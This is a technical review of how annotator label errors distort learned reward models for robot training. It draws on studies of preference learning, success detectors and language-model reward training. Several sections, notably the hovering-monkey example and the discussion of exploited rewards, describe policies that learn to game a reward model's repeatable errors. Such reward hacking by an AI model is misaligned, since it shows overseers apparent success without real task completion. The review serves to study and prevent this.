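In Sun and colleagues' study, senior reviewers settled every split between annotators as a success or a failure, except for recordings that the team discarded. This suggests that there was usually a correct answer. But reviewers can reach a verdict by agreeing on how to read the instruction, as well as by noticing something that an annotator missed. Without a record of their reasons, we can't tell how many of the splits were errors.

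In the Playhouse review, the DeepMind team classed 11 of the 41 failure labels that came from the way annotators judged as mistakes, and the other 30 as strictness or ambiguity. The team made this classification without asking the annotators to look again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did ask their annotators to look again in a language study, and a good deal of disagreement remained after the annotators had withdrawn the labels they no longer stood by.

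The error rate therefore depends on whether strict and ambiguous cases count as errors. Out of 100 typical human attempts in the Playhouse, annotators mark 73 as successes and 27 as failures. If the 100 reviewed failures are representative, about 3 of those 27 are mistakes and another 8 are strict or ambiguous. Assuming that every success label is correct, annotators wrongly marked 3 of 76 successes as failures, or about 4%, if only the mistakes count as errors. If all 11 count, they wrongly marked 11 of 84, or about 13%.

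Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are correct. Two annotators might both mark the row of plants as a failure, or both miss the cup falling off the shelf. Reference episodes catch the missed cup because someone has established what happened. They are less decisive about the plants because the trusted label reflects the research team's own view of how a row should look. A strict annotator would score as more accurate with a strict team than with a lenient one, even if they judged the video the same way.

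## What do wrong labels do to the reward model?

If annotators mark one in ten completed gear insertions as failures, the reward model learns that insertions like those fail one time in ten. The harm depends on which episodes are mislabeled as well as how many, so two datasets with the same rate of wrong labels can produce very different reward models.

### Where the errors fall

| Pattern | Chance of a wrong label | Possible cause |
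|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | The same for every episode | Annotators occasionally press the wrong key |
| Uneven flips | Different for successes and failures | Strict annotators reject some sound attempts but rarely pass a bad one |
| Concentrated flips | Much higher for hard episodes | The gripper hides the decisive moment |

Real labels usually contain both random flips and flips concentrated on certain kinds of examples. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that concentrated flips are typical of preference labels for language models, because people disagree most about complex or ambiguous material. People who label robot data disagree over things like vague words and hidden objects, which suggests that their flips are concentrated too.

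### What the model learns instead

Let p be the true probability that an episode is a success, given what the recording shows. Let a be the false-failure rate, the share of successes that annotators label as failures, and b the false-success rate, the share of failures that they label as successes. An episode can get a success label in two ways. It can succeed and get the right label, or fail and get the wrong one:

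probability of a success label = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p) = (1 − a − b) × p + b

Cross-entropy pushes the model's score towards the probability that an episode is labelled a success, rather than the probability p that it actually succeeded. Suppose that 100 successful episodes look alike and 90 of them are labelled as successes. A score of 0.90 gives an average loss of 0.33, while a score of 0.99 gives a higher loss of 0.47, even though it is closer to the truth.

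With a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, the formula becomes 0.88 × p + 0.02. The model learns to give a score of 0.90 when success is certain, 0.46 when the chance is even and 0.02 when failure is certain. The scores span a narrower range, but their order stays the same as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

The smaller scale still causes problems for any rule that uses the score itself. For example, a robot that stops only when the score passes 0.95 would never stop, because no episode scores above 0.90.

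Uneven flips also change the meaning of a fixed cutoff. Suppose a success detector reports success when the score is above 0.5. With the rates above, an episode needs a true success probability of about 55% to pass. If strict annotators reject 40% of successes and b is still 0.02, it needs about 83%. If lenient annotators instead pass 40% of failures and reject 2% of successes, it needs only about 17%. The model still ranks the episodes correctly in all three cases.

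Other losses respond differently to the same errors. For a group of frames that look alike, the success loss that Cabi and colleagues used for reward sketches is lowest at a score of 0.9 if more than half of the labels are successes, and at 0.7 if fewer than half are. If the frames are clear successes, mislabeling 10% of them leaves the score at 0.9, but mislabeling 55% lowers it to 0.7. Cross-entropy would lower the score gradually as the error rate rose.

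### Flipped comparisons

For preferences, uniform flips are a natural starting point, since the order in which an annotator sees two clips is usually arbitrary. If a careful annotator prefers attempt A with probability P, and 10% of the answers get flipped, the recorded labels favour A with probability 0.8 × P + 0.1, which is at most 0.9. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in utility equals the log-odds of the preference, so the largest gap that the labels for one pair can support is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), about 2.2.

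| Careful annotators prefer A | Utility gap without flips | Utility gap with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| Always | No limit | 2.20 |

Wrong labels shrink strong preferences the most. A 99% preference loses more than half its size, compared with about a fifth for a weak one, so the model is worse at distinguishing a much better attempt from a somewhat better one.

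The limit of 2.2 applies to each pair on its own. Suppose that everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and that each comparison appears equally often, with 10% of its labels flipped. A gap of 2.2 would fit each pair best, but the three gaps can't all be 2.2 because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best overall fit puts neighbouring attempts about 1.6 apart and A and C about 3.3 apart, still in the correct order.

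### Why errors on hard episodes are worse

All of this assumes that a and b are the same for every episode. If they vary, the order can change.

Suppose a gear slips off its shaft behind the gripper, and annotators miss the slip and label 6 out of 10 such episodes as successes. A model that matches the labels gives these failures a score of 0.6. In another group of episodes, the gear is fully on but looks loose from the camera angle, and annotators reject half of them. The model gives those successes a score of 0.5. It therefore ranks a failed attempt above a completed one, and more labels from the same annotators will only reinforce that ranking.

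For an episode whose label is wrong with probability ρ, Pan and colleagues write the expected loss as (1 − ρ) times the loss against the correct label plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one. If labels are binary and ρ exceeds one half, the score that minimises this expected loss is on the wrong side of 0.5.

The average flip rate can look harmless even when labels on hard episodes are often wrong. If one episode in ten is hard and has a 40% chance of a wrong label, and the others have a 1% chance, the overall rate is 4.9%. A team that tested its annotators only on clear reference episodes would measure 1%.

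Errors on close comparisons are less harmful if they go in both directions. When two attempts are equally good, labels that split evenly between them are correct on average and match the equal probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model assigns. Errors are harmful when annotators share a bias, such as consistently preferring the faster of two attempts when the task defines success only by the result.

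### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of erroneous preferences in simulated control. In place of a human annotator, a program compared two short clips by adding up the true reward in each, and the team could give it one weakness at a time. The tasks were walking with two simulated bodies, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target area.

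One simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the clips showed. Another followed the Bradley-Terry model, so it answered almost at random on close comparisons and rarely made a mistake on clear ones. Others rated similar clips as equal, skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, or gave more weight to the end of a clip.

Both training methods that Lee and colleagues tried did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. The scores are the trained agent's average performance over ten runs, excluding the best and worst runs, so they reflect both errors in the reward model and anything that went wrong afterwards.

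The Bradley-Terry teacher probably gave poor results because labels were limited. Its errors are exactly the kind that the reward model's formula assumes, so with unlimited labels they would cause no distortion. In practice, though, each pair gets one answer. If a teacher prefers the better clip 60% of the time, even 25 answers about the same pair would give the wrong majority about 15% of the time.

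On one of the walking tasks, a teacher that declared ties or declined some comparisons produced better agents than one that always picked the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference. Forcing a choice between nearly equal clips may therefore do some harm even when the choice is correct. Human annotators face the same forced choice when an interface offers only "A" or "B".

The result for 10% flips has become a standard argument for methods that tolerate wrong labels. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite it as evidence that 10% wrong preferences can "dramatically degrade" performance, which is stronger than the original claim that methods "often suffer". They also used uniform flips to test their own method on six simulated manipulation and walking tasks. They chose this pattern because it had been the most damaging in the earlier benchmark, and they expected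 a method that handled the hardest case to handle easier ones. But none of that benchmark's simulated teachers made errors that were both concentrated on hard clips and consistently in one direction, so uniform flips were only the most damaging of the patterns tested.

*RIME* also helps explain why a small set of labels is vulnerable. The formulas above describe many similar episodes whose errors average out. A neural network trained on few comparisons can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. According to Cheng and colleagues, networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit the errors later.

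Training pushes a reward model to memorise wrong labels because a few of them can account for most of the loss. Suppose the model has learned the general pattern and its loss on each correctly labelled comparison is at most 0.1, which means it gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.905. Its loss on a flipped label is then at least −ln(1 − 0.905), or about 2.35. In a batch of 100 comparisons with 10 flips, the flipped labels account for at least 72% of the total loss, so further training can reduce the loss most by fitting those ten errors.

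This gap in loss also makes wrong labels easier to find, and *RIME* uses it to filter them. The gap disappears on hard comparisons, because if the model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whichever label the annotator recorded.

### Human mistakes and human preferences

Simulated teachers make only the errors that researchers program into them. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated labels with human ones. The study used video games rather than robot tasks, but a game's score provides a true reward to check against. Contractors compared clips of about 1.7 seconds from nine games, making up to 6,800 comparisons per game. The agents also learned from an expert player's demonstrations.

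In most games, human labels worked about as well as labels computed from the score. They worked better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors' mistake rates were between 5% and 10%. To find out whether such mistakes explained the worse results, the team flipped some simulated labels and trained agents on them. Flipping labels at those rates made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none, and only a few comparisons are informative. A wrong label on one of those few probably matters more. A robot that seldom completes its task has a similar problem, because most comparisons are between two failures.

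Random flips had little effect on most games, so the poor results in Pong and Breakout need another explanation. Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge they had also penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. The contractors would probably have given the same labels again, and those labels were wrong only if the task was to maximise the score rather than to play sensibly. Random flips can't reproduce this kind of error, because the model learns it as part of the task.

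The team also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. In Q*bert, where the player scores by covering tiles, the rewards learned from human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the total learned reward matched the score well. Imprecise short-range scores can add up to a good measure of a long episode, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

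The Atari agents seem to have tolerated mistakes better than the agents in *B-Pref*. One possible reason is that Ibarz and colleagues kept Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, so the loss compares the labels with 0.9 × P + 0.05 instead of P. This is equivalent to expecting a flip rate of 5%, because half of the random answers are right by luck. The basic loss in *B-Pref* has no such term. But the Atari agents also had demonstrations, and the tasks were different, so it isn't clear how much the allowance helped.

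### Language models: accuracy hides the damage

The control experiments mostly measure how the trained agent performs. Cao and colleagues measured reward models directly on assembly tasks, but they varied what the labels recorded rather than how many were wrong. The clearest recent figures on how a known rate of flipped labels affects the reward model come from work on language models.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on 160,800 comparisons of chatbot responses, after swapping the preferred and rejected response in a random share of them. All the models were tested on the same test set, which kept its original labels.

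Swapping 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points and the smaller model performed at chance. The reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one, fell much sooner, halving at 16.3% swaps in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one.

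This is roughly what the formula for uniform flips predicts, since accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, while the margin depends on their scale. For comparisons where the clean model would have 50% to 90% confidence, the formula predicts that swapping 16.3% of the labels should leave 55% to 67% of the margin, and swapping 32.6% should leave 26% to 35%. The smaller model lost slightly more of its margin than predicted, and the larger one lost much less. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but two models are too few to establish that.

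Many of a reward model's judgements can change even when its accuracy drops only slightly. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model disagreed with the clean model on 11% of test comparisons. Its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower, so about 6% of the comparisons must have changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two clean models trained from different random starting points would probably also disagree on some comparisons, so the swapped labels may not account for all of these changes.

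As its labels got worse, the model relied more on response length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped. A reward model for robots could learn similar shortcuts, such as rewarding a gripper for being near the object.

Wu also tested concentrated errors by swapping the labels on either the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins (the hard ones) or the 30% with the largest (the easy ones). Both networks lost nearly all of the signal after the hard swap but kept most of it after the easy one. The smaller model's answers changed on 40% of test comparisons after the hard swap, 23% after the easy swap, and 44% after half of all labels were swapped at random.

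This supports the concern about hard episodes, although the test was extreme. Every label in the hard group was wrong, and human annotators would seldom be wrong so consistently. The small effect of the easy swap is also odd, since it left no correct labels among the clearest comparisons. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close calls, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

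Annotators may not notice that their choice was recorded wrongly, even when they see the record. In the same paper, 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot responses, and on 4 of 20 trials the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They then had to explain why they had chosen it. They noticed the switch in 9% of cases, and some gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. The rate for robot labels could be quite different, because the page showed only one response and because people may remember a robot dropping a cup better than they remember a paragraph of text.

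### Wrong by one level

A label on a graded scale can be slightly wrong. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a language reward model on comparisons graded from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They either shifted labels by one level in a random direction or replaced them with a random grade. The table gives the model's accuracy on two public benchmarks.

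| Labels changed | Moved one level: RewardBench | Moved one level: RM-Bench | Random grade: RewardBench | Random grade: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Moving every label by one level had almost no effect, probably because such a move never reverses a preference. A "slightly better" can become a tie or a "better", but not a "slightly worse".

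Replacing a label with a random grade can reverse a preference, because three of the seven grades point the opposite way from any clear preference. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of clear preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. At 25%, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance at this level matches the baseline. It is unclear whether the drop is real, because the results for moved labels dip at 75% and recover at 100%, which suggests that chance alone can shift a score by three or four points.

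The paper calls the one-level moves "systematic", but their direction was random, so they cancelled out on average. A strict annotator who always gives a robot a 3 where others give a 4 makes errors in one direction, which don't cancel out. The experiment also used comparisons, which depend only on the order of the grades. If a robot's reward comes from the grade itself, as in *RoboReward*, moving every grade down by one would lower the reward even though the order stayed the same.

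### When the test labels are wrong

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy against human labels, and those contain errors too. If the model's true accuracy is A, the test labels have a flip rate of e, and the two make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = A × (1 − e) + (1 − A) × e

A model that is 95% accurate scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86% when tested against labels with 10% errors. A perfect model would score 90%. Label errors also shrink the differences between models, which are multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the label error rate. A model that is 90% accurate would score 82%, so its five-point gap from the first model would measure as four.

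Wrong test labels may have lowered the measured balanced accuracy of Du and colleagues' Playhouse detectors, which was 85%. Playhouse annotators were about 90% accurate on reference episodes. If the test labels were also 90% accurate, with equal numbers of successes and failures and the same error rate for both, the detectors' true accuracy would be about 94%. The correction would be smaller if several annotators labelled the same episode, because the majority label would have been more accurate.

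Rare successes make the problem worse. In 1,000 episodes with 50 true successes, annotators with the error rates used earlier (a = 0.10 and b = 0.02) would correctly label 45 of the successes but also label 19 of the 950 failures as successes. A perfect detector would match 45 of the 64 success labels, or 70%, and 99.5% of the failure labels. Its balanced accuracy would be 85%, even though 97.6% of the test labels are correct.

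Noisy test labels also make flips in the training data look less harmful. In the chatbot collection that Wu used, researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of comparisons. Wu takes this to imply 10% to 15% noise, but two people making independent errors at the same rate would each have to be wrong about 25% of the time to agree so rarely. If the test labels had that flip rate, the measured loss would be about half the real loss, so the 0.9-point drop measured with 10% of the training labels swapped would mean a real drop of nearly two points.

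If the model and the test labels share errors, measured accuracy is too high. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the test episodes because they overlook a gear slipping off behind the gripper. A model trained on labels from the same annotators may repeat all of those errors and make its own errors on another 5% of the episodes. It would then agree with 95% of the labels but be right about only 85% of the episodes.

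Software that searches for suspicious labels can miss errors that the model has learned from the annotators. One such program, Cleanlab, looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and a learned error produces no conflict. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to estimate the share of labels that might be wrong in five language datasets, and got figures from 1.4% to 47.8%. They then used three datasets with low figures as reliable test sets. But a low figure can mean either that the labels are correct or that the model repeats the annotators' mistakes.

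## What do the reward model's errors do to the robot's behaviour?

Training adjusts the policy in response to the reward model's scores, so an error can affect what the robot does next. When the reward model marks a success as a failure, the robot gets no reward for something it should repeat. A false success rewards a failure and makes it more common, which gives the reward model more chances to repeat the mistake.

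### Missing rewards

False failures mainly slow training. In the real-robot experiments in *RoboReward*, each training run began with 20 attempts by the original policy. That policy succeeded at the pick-and-place task 5% of the time, so 20 attempts would contain one success on average, with a 36% chance of none. If a reward model missed half of all successes, the chance of starting with no rewarded successes would rise to 60%, and the robot would need about twice as many attempts to collect the same number of them.

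The reward model's errors do more damage when they always affect the same way of doing the task. If the model recognises a gear insertion when the arm comes in from the left but not from the right, training will move the policy towards the left. This does no harm if the robot can always reach the shaft from there, but if something blocks the left side, the robot may never learn the task.

This shift also makes false failures rarer, because the robot makes fewer of the attempts that the reward model misjudges. The robot makes more of the attempts that the reward model wrongly counts as successes, so false successes become more common.

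### When most attempts fail

Suppose a success detector correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The table shows what happens in 100 attempts by robots of different ability.

| Robot's success rate | Rewarded successes | Rewarded failures | Share of rewards that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 80% | 72 | 2 | 97% |

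The detector is equally accurate in every row, but a policy that rarely succeeds gets most of its rewards for failed attempts. This is a good reason to start from a policy that already works some of the time.

At a 5% success rate, false successes do more than false failures to lower the share of predicted successes that are genuine. Halving the false-success rate would raise that share from 32% to 49%, while halving the false-failure rate would raise it only to 33%.

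### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

Rewards can still train a good policy when only 32% of them go to real successes. If the reward model is equally likely to mistake any kind of failure for a success, a real success earns a reward 90% of the time and any failure earns one 10% of the time, so the robot still does best by succeeding.

Now suppose the task is to put a toy monkey on a towel, and all the false successes come from one kind of failure, in which the robot holds the monkey above the towel without letting go. The robot does this in 9.5 of the first 100 attempts. The detector passes every one and rejects all other failures. Its false-success rate is still 10%, but the robot now earns a reward every time it holds the monkey above the towel, and only 90% of the time when it actually puts the monkey down on it.

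Assume a very simple training rule in which, after each round, the new policy repeats the rewarded attempts in the proportions in which they occurred.

| Training rounds | True success rate, errors spread evenly | True success rate, errors all on hovering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 30% |
| 3 | 97% | 28% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 16% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 6% |

After the first round, both robots succeed in 32% of attempts. By round 20, the second robot hovers in 94% of its attempts and earns a reward in 99% of them, so a graph of its reward would look like nearly perfect performance.

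The detector never changes in this example. It catches 90% of failures at first, but after one round the only remaining failure is hovering, which it always misses. Accuracy measured on old episodes can therefore be badly out of date for new ones. Real training algorithms take smaller steps, and real robots can't repeat a behaviour exactly, so the decline would be less regular.

### Exploited rewards on real robots

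The hovering monkey is based on a real mistake. *RoboReward* tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's vision-language model for robotics, as a source of rewards. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey apparently still in the gripper above the towel. It also gave 5 to an attempt where the gripper missed a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only 2 to one where the robot opened the drawer. When asked to describe the monkey video, the model wrote that the robot placed the toy on the towel, which the video does not clearly show.

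In the Robometer project, Liang and colleagues found that the smaller of the two *RoboReward* models often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. They used the scores both to reward the robot and to end episodes. A false success therefore reinforced the wrong grasp and ended the attempt before the robot could put the object down and try the right one.

Cabi and colleagues used two or three rounds of new sketches to correct "delusions", or undeserved high scores. These appeared mostly in early rounds, when the reward model had learned from too few kinds of situation. The new sketches work partly because a policy that exploits an error makes it easy to find. In the monkey example, fewer than 10 of the first 100 episodes show hovering, but after one round of training 68 do. An annotator who looks at recordings of the new policy will almost certainly notice it, whereas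 one who labels more of the old recordings might see only a few cases.

The final policies in that project lifted a green object in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60% under normal conditions, and lifted a cloth in 74%. A human operator judged these trials, so the reward model's errors did not affect the scoring.

### A large gain from imperfect labels

A policy trained on an imperfect reward can still perform well. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a Playhouse agent trained on the learned reward succeeded in 89% of live interactions, as judged by the people giving the instructions. That was about 93% of the human players' success rate. An agent trained only to imitate people did significantly worse. Reward training also roughly doubled the success rate on a scripted test, not used in training, of putting one object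 next to another.

Playhouse annotators were only about 90% accurate on reference episodes in DeepMind's other study, and their progress marks probably contained mistakes too. The agent probably didn't learn to exploit those mistakes partly because it kept imitating people. It started from the imitation agent's weights, and the team kept training it on recordings of people alongside the reward. This discourages behaviour that people rarely show, including most of the strange behaviour that a reward model might score highly by accident. The starting agent was also often competent already, so a larger share of its rewards would have been genuine than for a beginner.

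The learned reward rose steadily during training, and by a similar amount on held-out episodes, which is evidence that the agent had not just memorised particular instructions. The agent could still have been exploiting the reward model's errors, because the same model scored both sets of episodes. The live judgements are much better evidence that the agent had improved.

### Good enough for resets

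Bousmalis and colleagues used success detectors while *RoboCat*'s robots practised, but counted the final results by hand. A detector error does a different amount of harm during practice than it would in the final count.

If a detector wrongly reports during practice that a gear is on its shaft, the robot may try to remove a gear that isn't there. That wastes an attempt, but the detector checks the scene again afterwards.

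The detectors also helped to prepare training data. *RoboCat*'s policy receives its task as a picture of the goal, so each recorded episode needs a goal picture. When the detector rejects an episode, the software uses the episode's own last frame. This frame is always a valid goal because it shows a state the robot reached, such as an apple lying beside the bowl. An episode wrongly marked as a failure can therefore still be used for training.

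For an episode that the detector accepts, the software can instead use the last frame of a different successful episode as the goal picture. If the detector wrongly accepts an episode in which the robot dropped the apple beside the bowl, the policy learns that doing this is a way to get the apple into the bowl, as the goal picture shows. The bad episode's last frame could also become the goal picture for a real success, so one false success can spoil more than one training example.

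When a reward model is used to report results, no later step corrects its errors. The 90% detector from the earlier example would give a measured success rate of 14% for a robot that actually succeeds 5% of the time.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better robot?

Reward models with lower error generally train more successful robot policies, although the evidence is limited. *RoboReward* tested this in three simulated tasks. It saved its reward model at several stages of training, measured each version's average error on a five-level progress scale, and then trained policies with each one. Lower error went with higher policy success, with a correlation of 0.83. However, the comparison included barely trained versions and one with no robot training, and such a wide range tends to produce a strong correlation. The result is therefore weaker evidence for choosing between two good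 reward models.

A second simulated experiment better isolates the effect of errors. A true yes-or-no reward from the simulator trained policies well, but a learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse. Both give the robot the same kind of feedback, so the gap must come mainly from the learned reward's errors. Learned progress scores did nearly as well as the true reward. This may be because a progress score can be off by one level and still rank a failure below a success, while any error on a yes-or-no scale scores a failure as a success or a success as a failure.

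Both *RoboReward* and the Robometer project also compared reward models on real robots, starting from the same policy each time.

| Task | Before training | Weaker reward model | Stronger reward model | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the monkey | 5% | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 50% (RoboReward 8B) | 75% |
| Open the drawer | 10% | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 80% (RoboReward 8B) | 90% |
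| One-stage task | 20% | 55% (RoboReward 4B) | 85% (Robometer) | Not tested |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% (RoboReward 4B) | 70% (Robometer) | Not tested |

The first two rows match the models' accuracy on *RoboReward*'s benchmark, where the average error was 0.906 levels for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 0.665 for RoboReward 8B. That difference of about a quarter of a level went with a gap of 35 to 40 percentage points in robot success. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 50% and 75% on the monkey task could easily be chance, but the difference between 10% and 50% is less likely to be.

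In the two-stage task, the reward model also decided when to move on to the second stage. Liang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with RoboReward 4B to inaccurate rewards and unreliable changes of stage. But the models differed in the amount of feedback they gave the robot as well as in accuracy, because Robometer scores every frame, while the RoboReward models score only the whole episode, from 1 to 5. In both papers, the stronger model was the one the team had built.

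Average error also doesn't distinguish missed successes from false ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and that a success should score 5 and a failure 1. One reward model gives every attempt a 1. Another scores every success correctly but also gives five of the failures a 5. Both have an average error of 0.2. False successes are usually the more dangerous error, but here the first model is useless because it gives every attempt the same score, so the robot has nothing to learn from. With the second model, half of the top scores still go to real successes.

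How well a reward model ranks failed, partial and successful attempts seems to be a better guide to its usefulness in training than how smoothly its scores rise during a success. Liang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks with different versions of Robometer. Policies trained with the full version learned fastest. That version also ranked attempts far better than the progress-only version, as described earlier, but the two tracked elapsed time in successful episodes almost equally well.

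A policy can fail even with a good reward model, so a robot's failure to learn doesn't necessarily mean the labels were bad. Cabi and colleagues kept their reward model fixed and changed the data and the training algorithm. The lifting policy succeeded in 80% of normal trials when it learned from all the stored recordings and in none when it learned only from lifting episodes. It succeeded in 30% when it learned from all the recordings with a simpler algorithm that predicted only the average future reward instead of the whole range of possible outcomes.

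### How much wrong reward can training tolerate?

Researchers who train language models disagree about how reward errors affect the trained model's behaviour. In the method they study, a model attempts a problem, and software gives it a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a recorded one and 0 otherwise. A wrong recorded answer causes both kinds of error at once, because the correct answer gets 0 and the wrong answer that matches the record gets 1.

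Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that no level of noise is safe. Earlier work had reported good results from training on only wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that dataset were right. They removed those and trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with correct answers when 10% of the recorded answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were.

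Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. In a sample of 600 questions about databases, 62% of the recorded answers needed correction. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that tolerance of wrong rewards depends on the model and the subject. They corrupted 0% to 90% of the recorded answers. Qwen models, which had seen a lot of maths and science before this training, still improved on new problems in those subjects when some rewards were wrong. Qwen got clearly worse on graph puzzles, and Llama on maths, once at least half the answers were corrupted.

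The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions. A loss of 1.5% at 10% noise is evidence against a "safe" level, but researchers could easily miss it if they were looking for the point where learning breaks down. Both papers tested Qwen models on maths, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The data also differed. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 tries, so every correctly labelled problem gave it some genuine reward.

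The source of the wrong answers probably matters more. Zhu and Kang took their main set from the same maths model that they then trained, so it already tended to make these mistakes. During training, the model received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and its attempts became less varied. This is the language-model equivalent of the hovering robot. If the model would hardly ever give a particular wrong answer, the error mostly just withholds reward.

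However, withholding deserved rewards can be at least as harmful as giving undeserved ones. When Zhu and Kang replaced every recorded answer with a random one, the model became worse than it had been before training. Part of the reason may be how the method scales rewards. It compares 16 answers to the same problem and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of the 16 answers earn a reward, each of those has an advantage of 1. If only one does, its advantage is 3.9. A single accidental match is therefore strongly reinforced, and because the data contain no correct answers, no genuine rewards outweigh it.

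The percentages from these papers don't transfer to robots, because a robot reward model repeats its errors across episodes. If it scores hovering as success, it will do so in every episode, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key mainly affects one problem. Robot rewards are therefore closer to Zhu and Kang's harmful case whenever the policy can already produce the behaviour that the reward model misjudges.

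The warning about training curves does apply to robots. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama's training reward was about the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. Nobody could have spotted a problem from that curve, or from the high rewards in Zhu and Kang's experiment. A robotics team that watches only its reward model's scores would miss such a problem too, and would need people to judge some of the new policy's episodes to find out whether the robot was improving.

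## Which precautions against label errors work?

Each precaution works on only some errors. A second annotator will usually catch a wrong keypress, but if the gripper hides the gear from view, the second annotator has to guess too. Researchers have tested most precautions on text and images, and only a few on robots, nearly all simulated.

### Rules, training and an "unclear" button

Written completion criteria can establish a correct label for an ambiguous episode, such as the one with the tissue roll on the rim of the tub. The criteria need to cover cases where annotators commonly disagree, such as when the robot drops something but recovers, succeeds but later undoes the result, or knocks over a plant on the way.

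Nobody seems to have measured how much a fixed rubric helps when people label robot video. The annotators in *PROVE* used one for every attempt, so their labels can't be compared with labels made without it. The closest before-and-after comparison is the language study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, but it measured the effect of a second look rather than of better rules.

A robotics team could run the missing test with two annotators. Each would label 200 episodes under the old instructions and another 200 of the same kind under the new ones. At 1.5 minutes per episode, the labeling would take 20 hours in total and cost $400 at the wage assumed earlier. The same design would work for testing annotator training.

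Careful preparation doesn't eliminate disagreement. In Sun and colleagues' study of computer-use agents, annotators disagreed on a quarter of the recordings, even though screening had cut about 1,500 draft instructions to about 800 and the annotators had tried the software first. Senior reviewers later re-examined 373 candidates for a set of hard cases and found that 18 of the labels, about 5%, were wrong. The results might have been worse without the preparation, but the study has no comparison group to test this.

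An "unclear" button lets annotators avoid guessing. *Candidate Labeling for Crowd Learning* (2018) proposes a broader version, in which an annotator who hesitates between several categories can select all of them. When the only categories are success and failure, selecting both means the same as "unclear".

Cheng and colleagues tested something similar with three of the simulated teachers from *B-Pref*: one that always picked the better clip, one that could declare a tie and one that could skip a pair. The table shows average results over five runs for PEBBLE, a common method of learning from preferences, and MRN, a later method designed to need fewer labels.

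| Task | Method | Always picks | Can declare a tie | Can skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (score) | PEBBLE | 877 | 931 | 904 |
| Two-legged walking (score) | MRN | 914 | 943 | 920 |
| Four-legged walking (score) | PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 |
| Four-legged walking (score) | MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 |
| Hammering (success rate) | PEBBLE | 37% | 53% | 55% |
| Hammering (success rate) | MRN | 67% | 44% | 52% |

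Ties and skips helped PEBBLE on all three tasks but helped MRN on only one. The hammering results had a standard deviation of 23 to 45 percentage points between runs, so even the larger differences could be due to chance.

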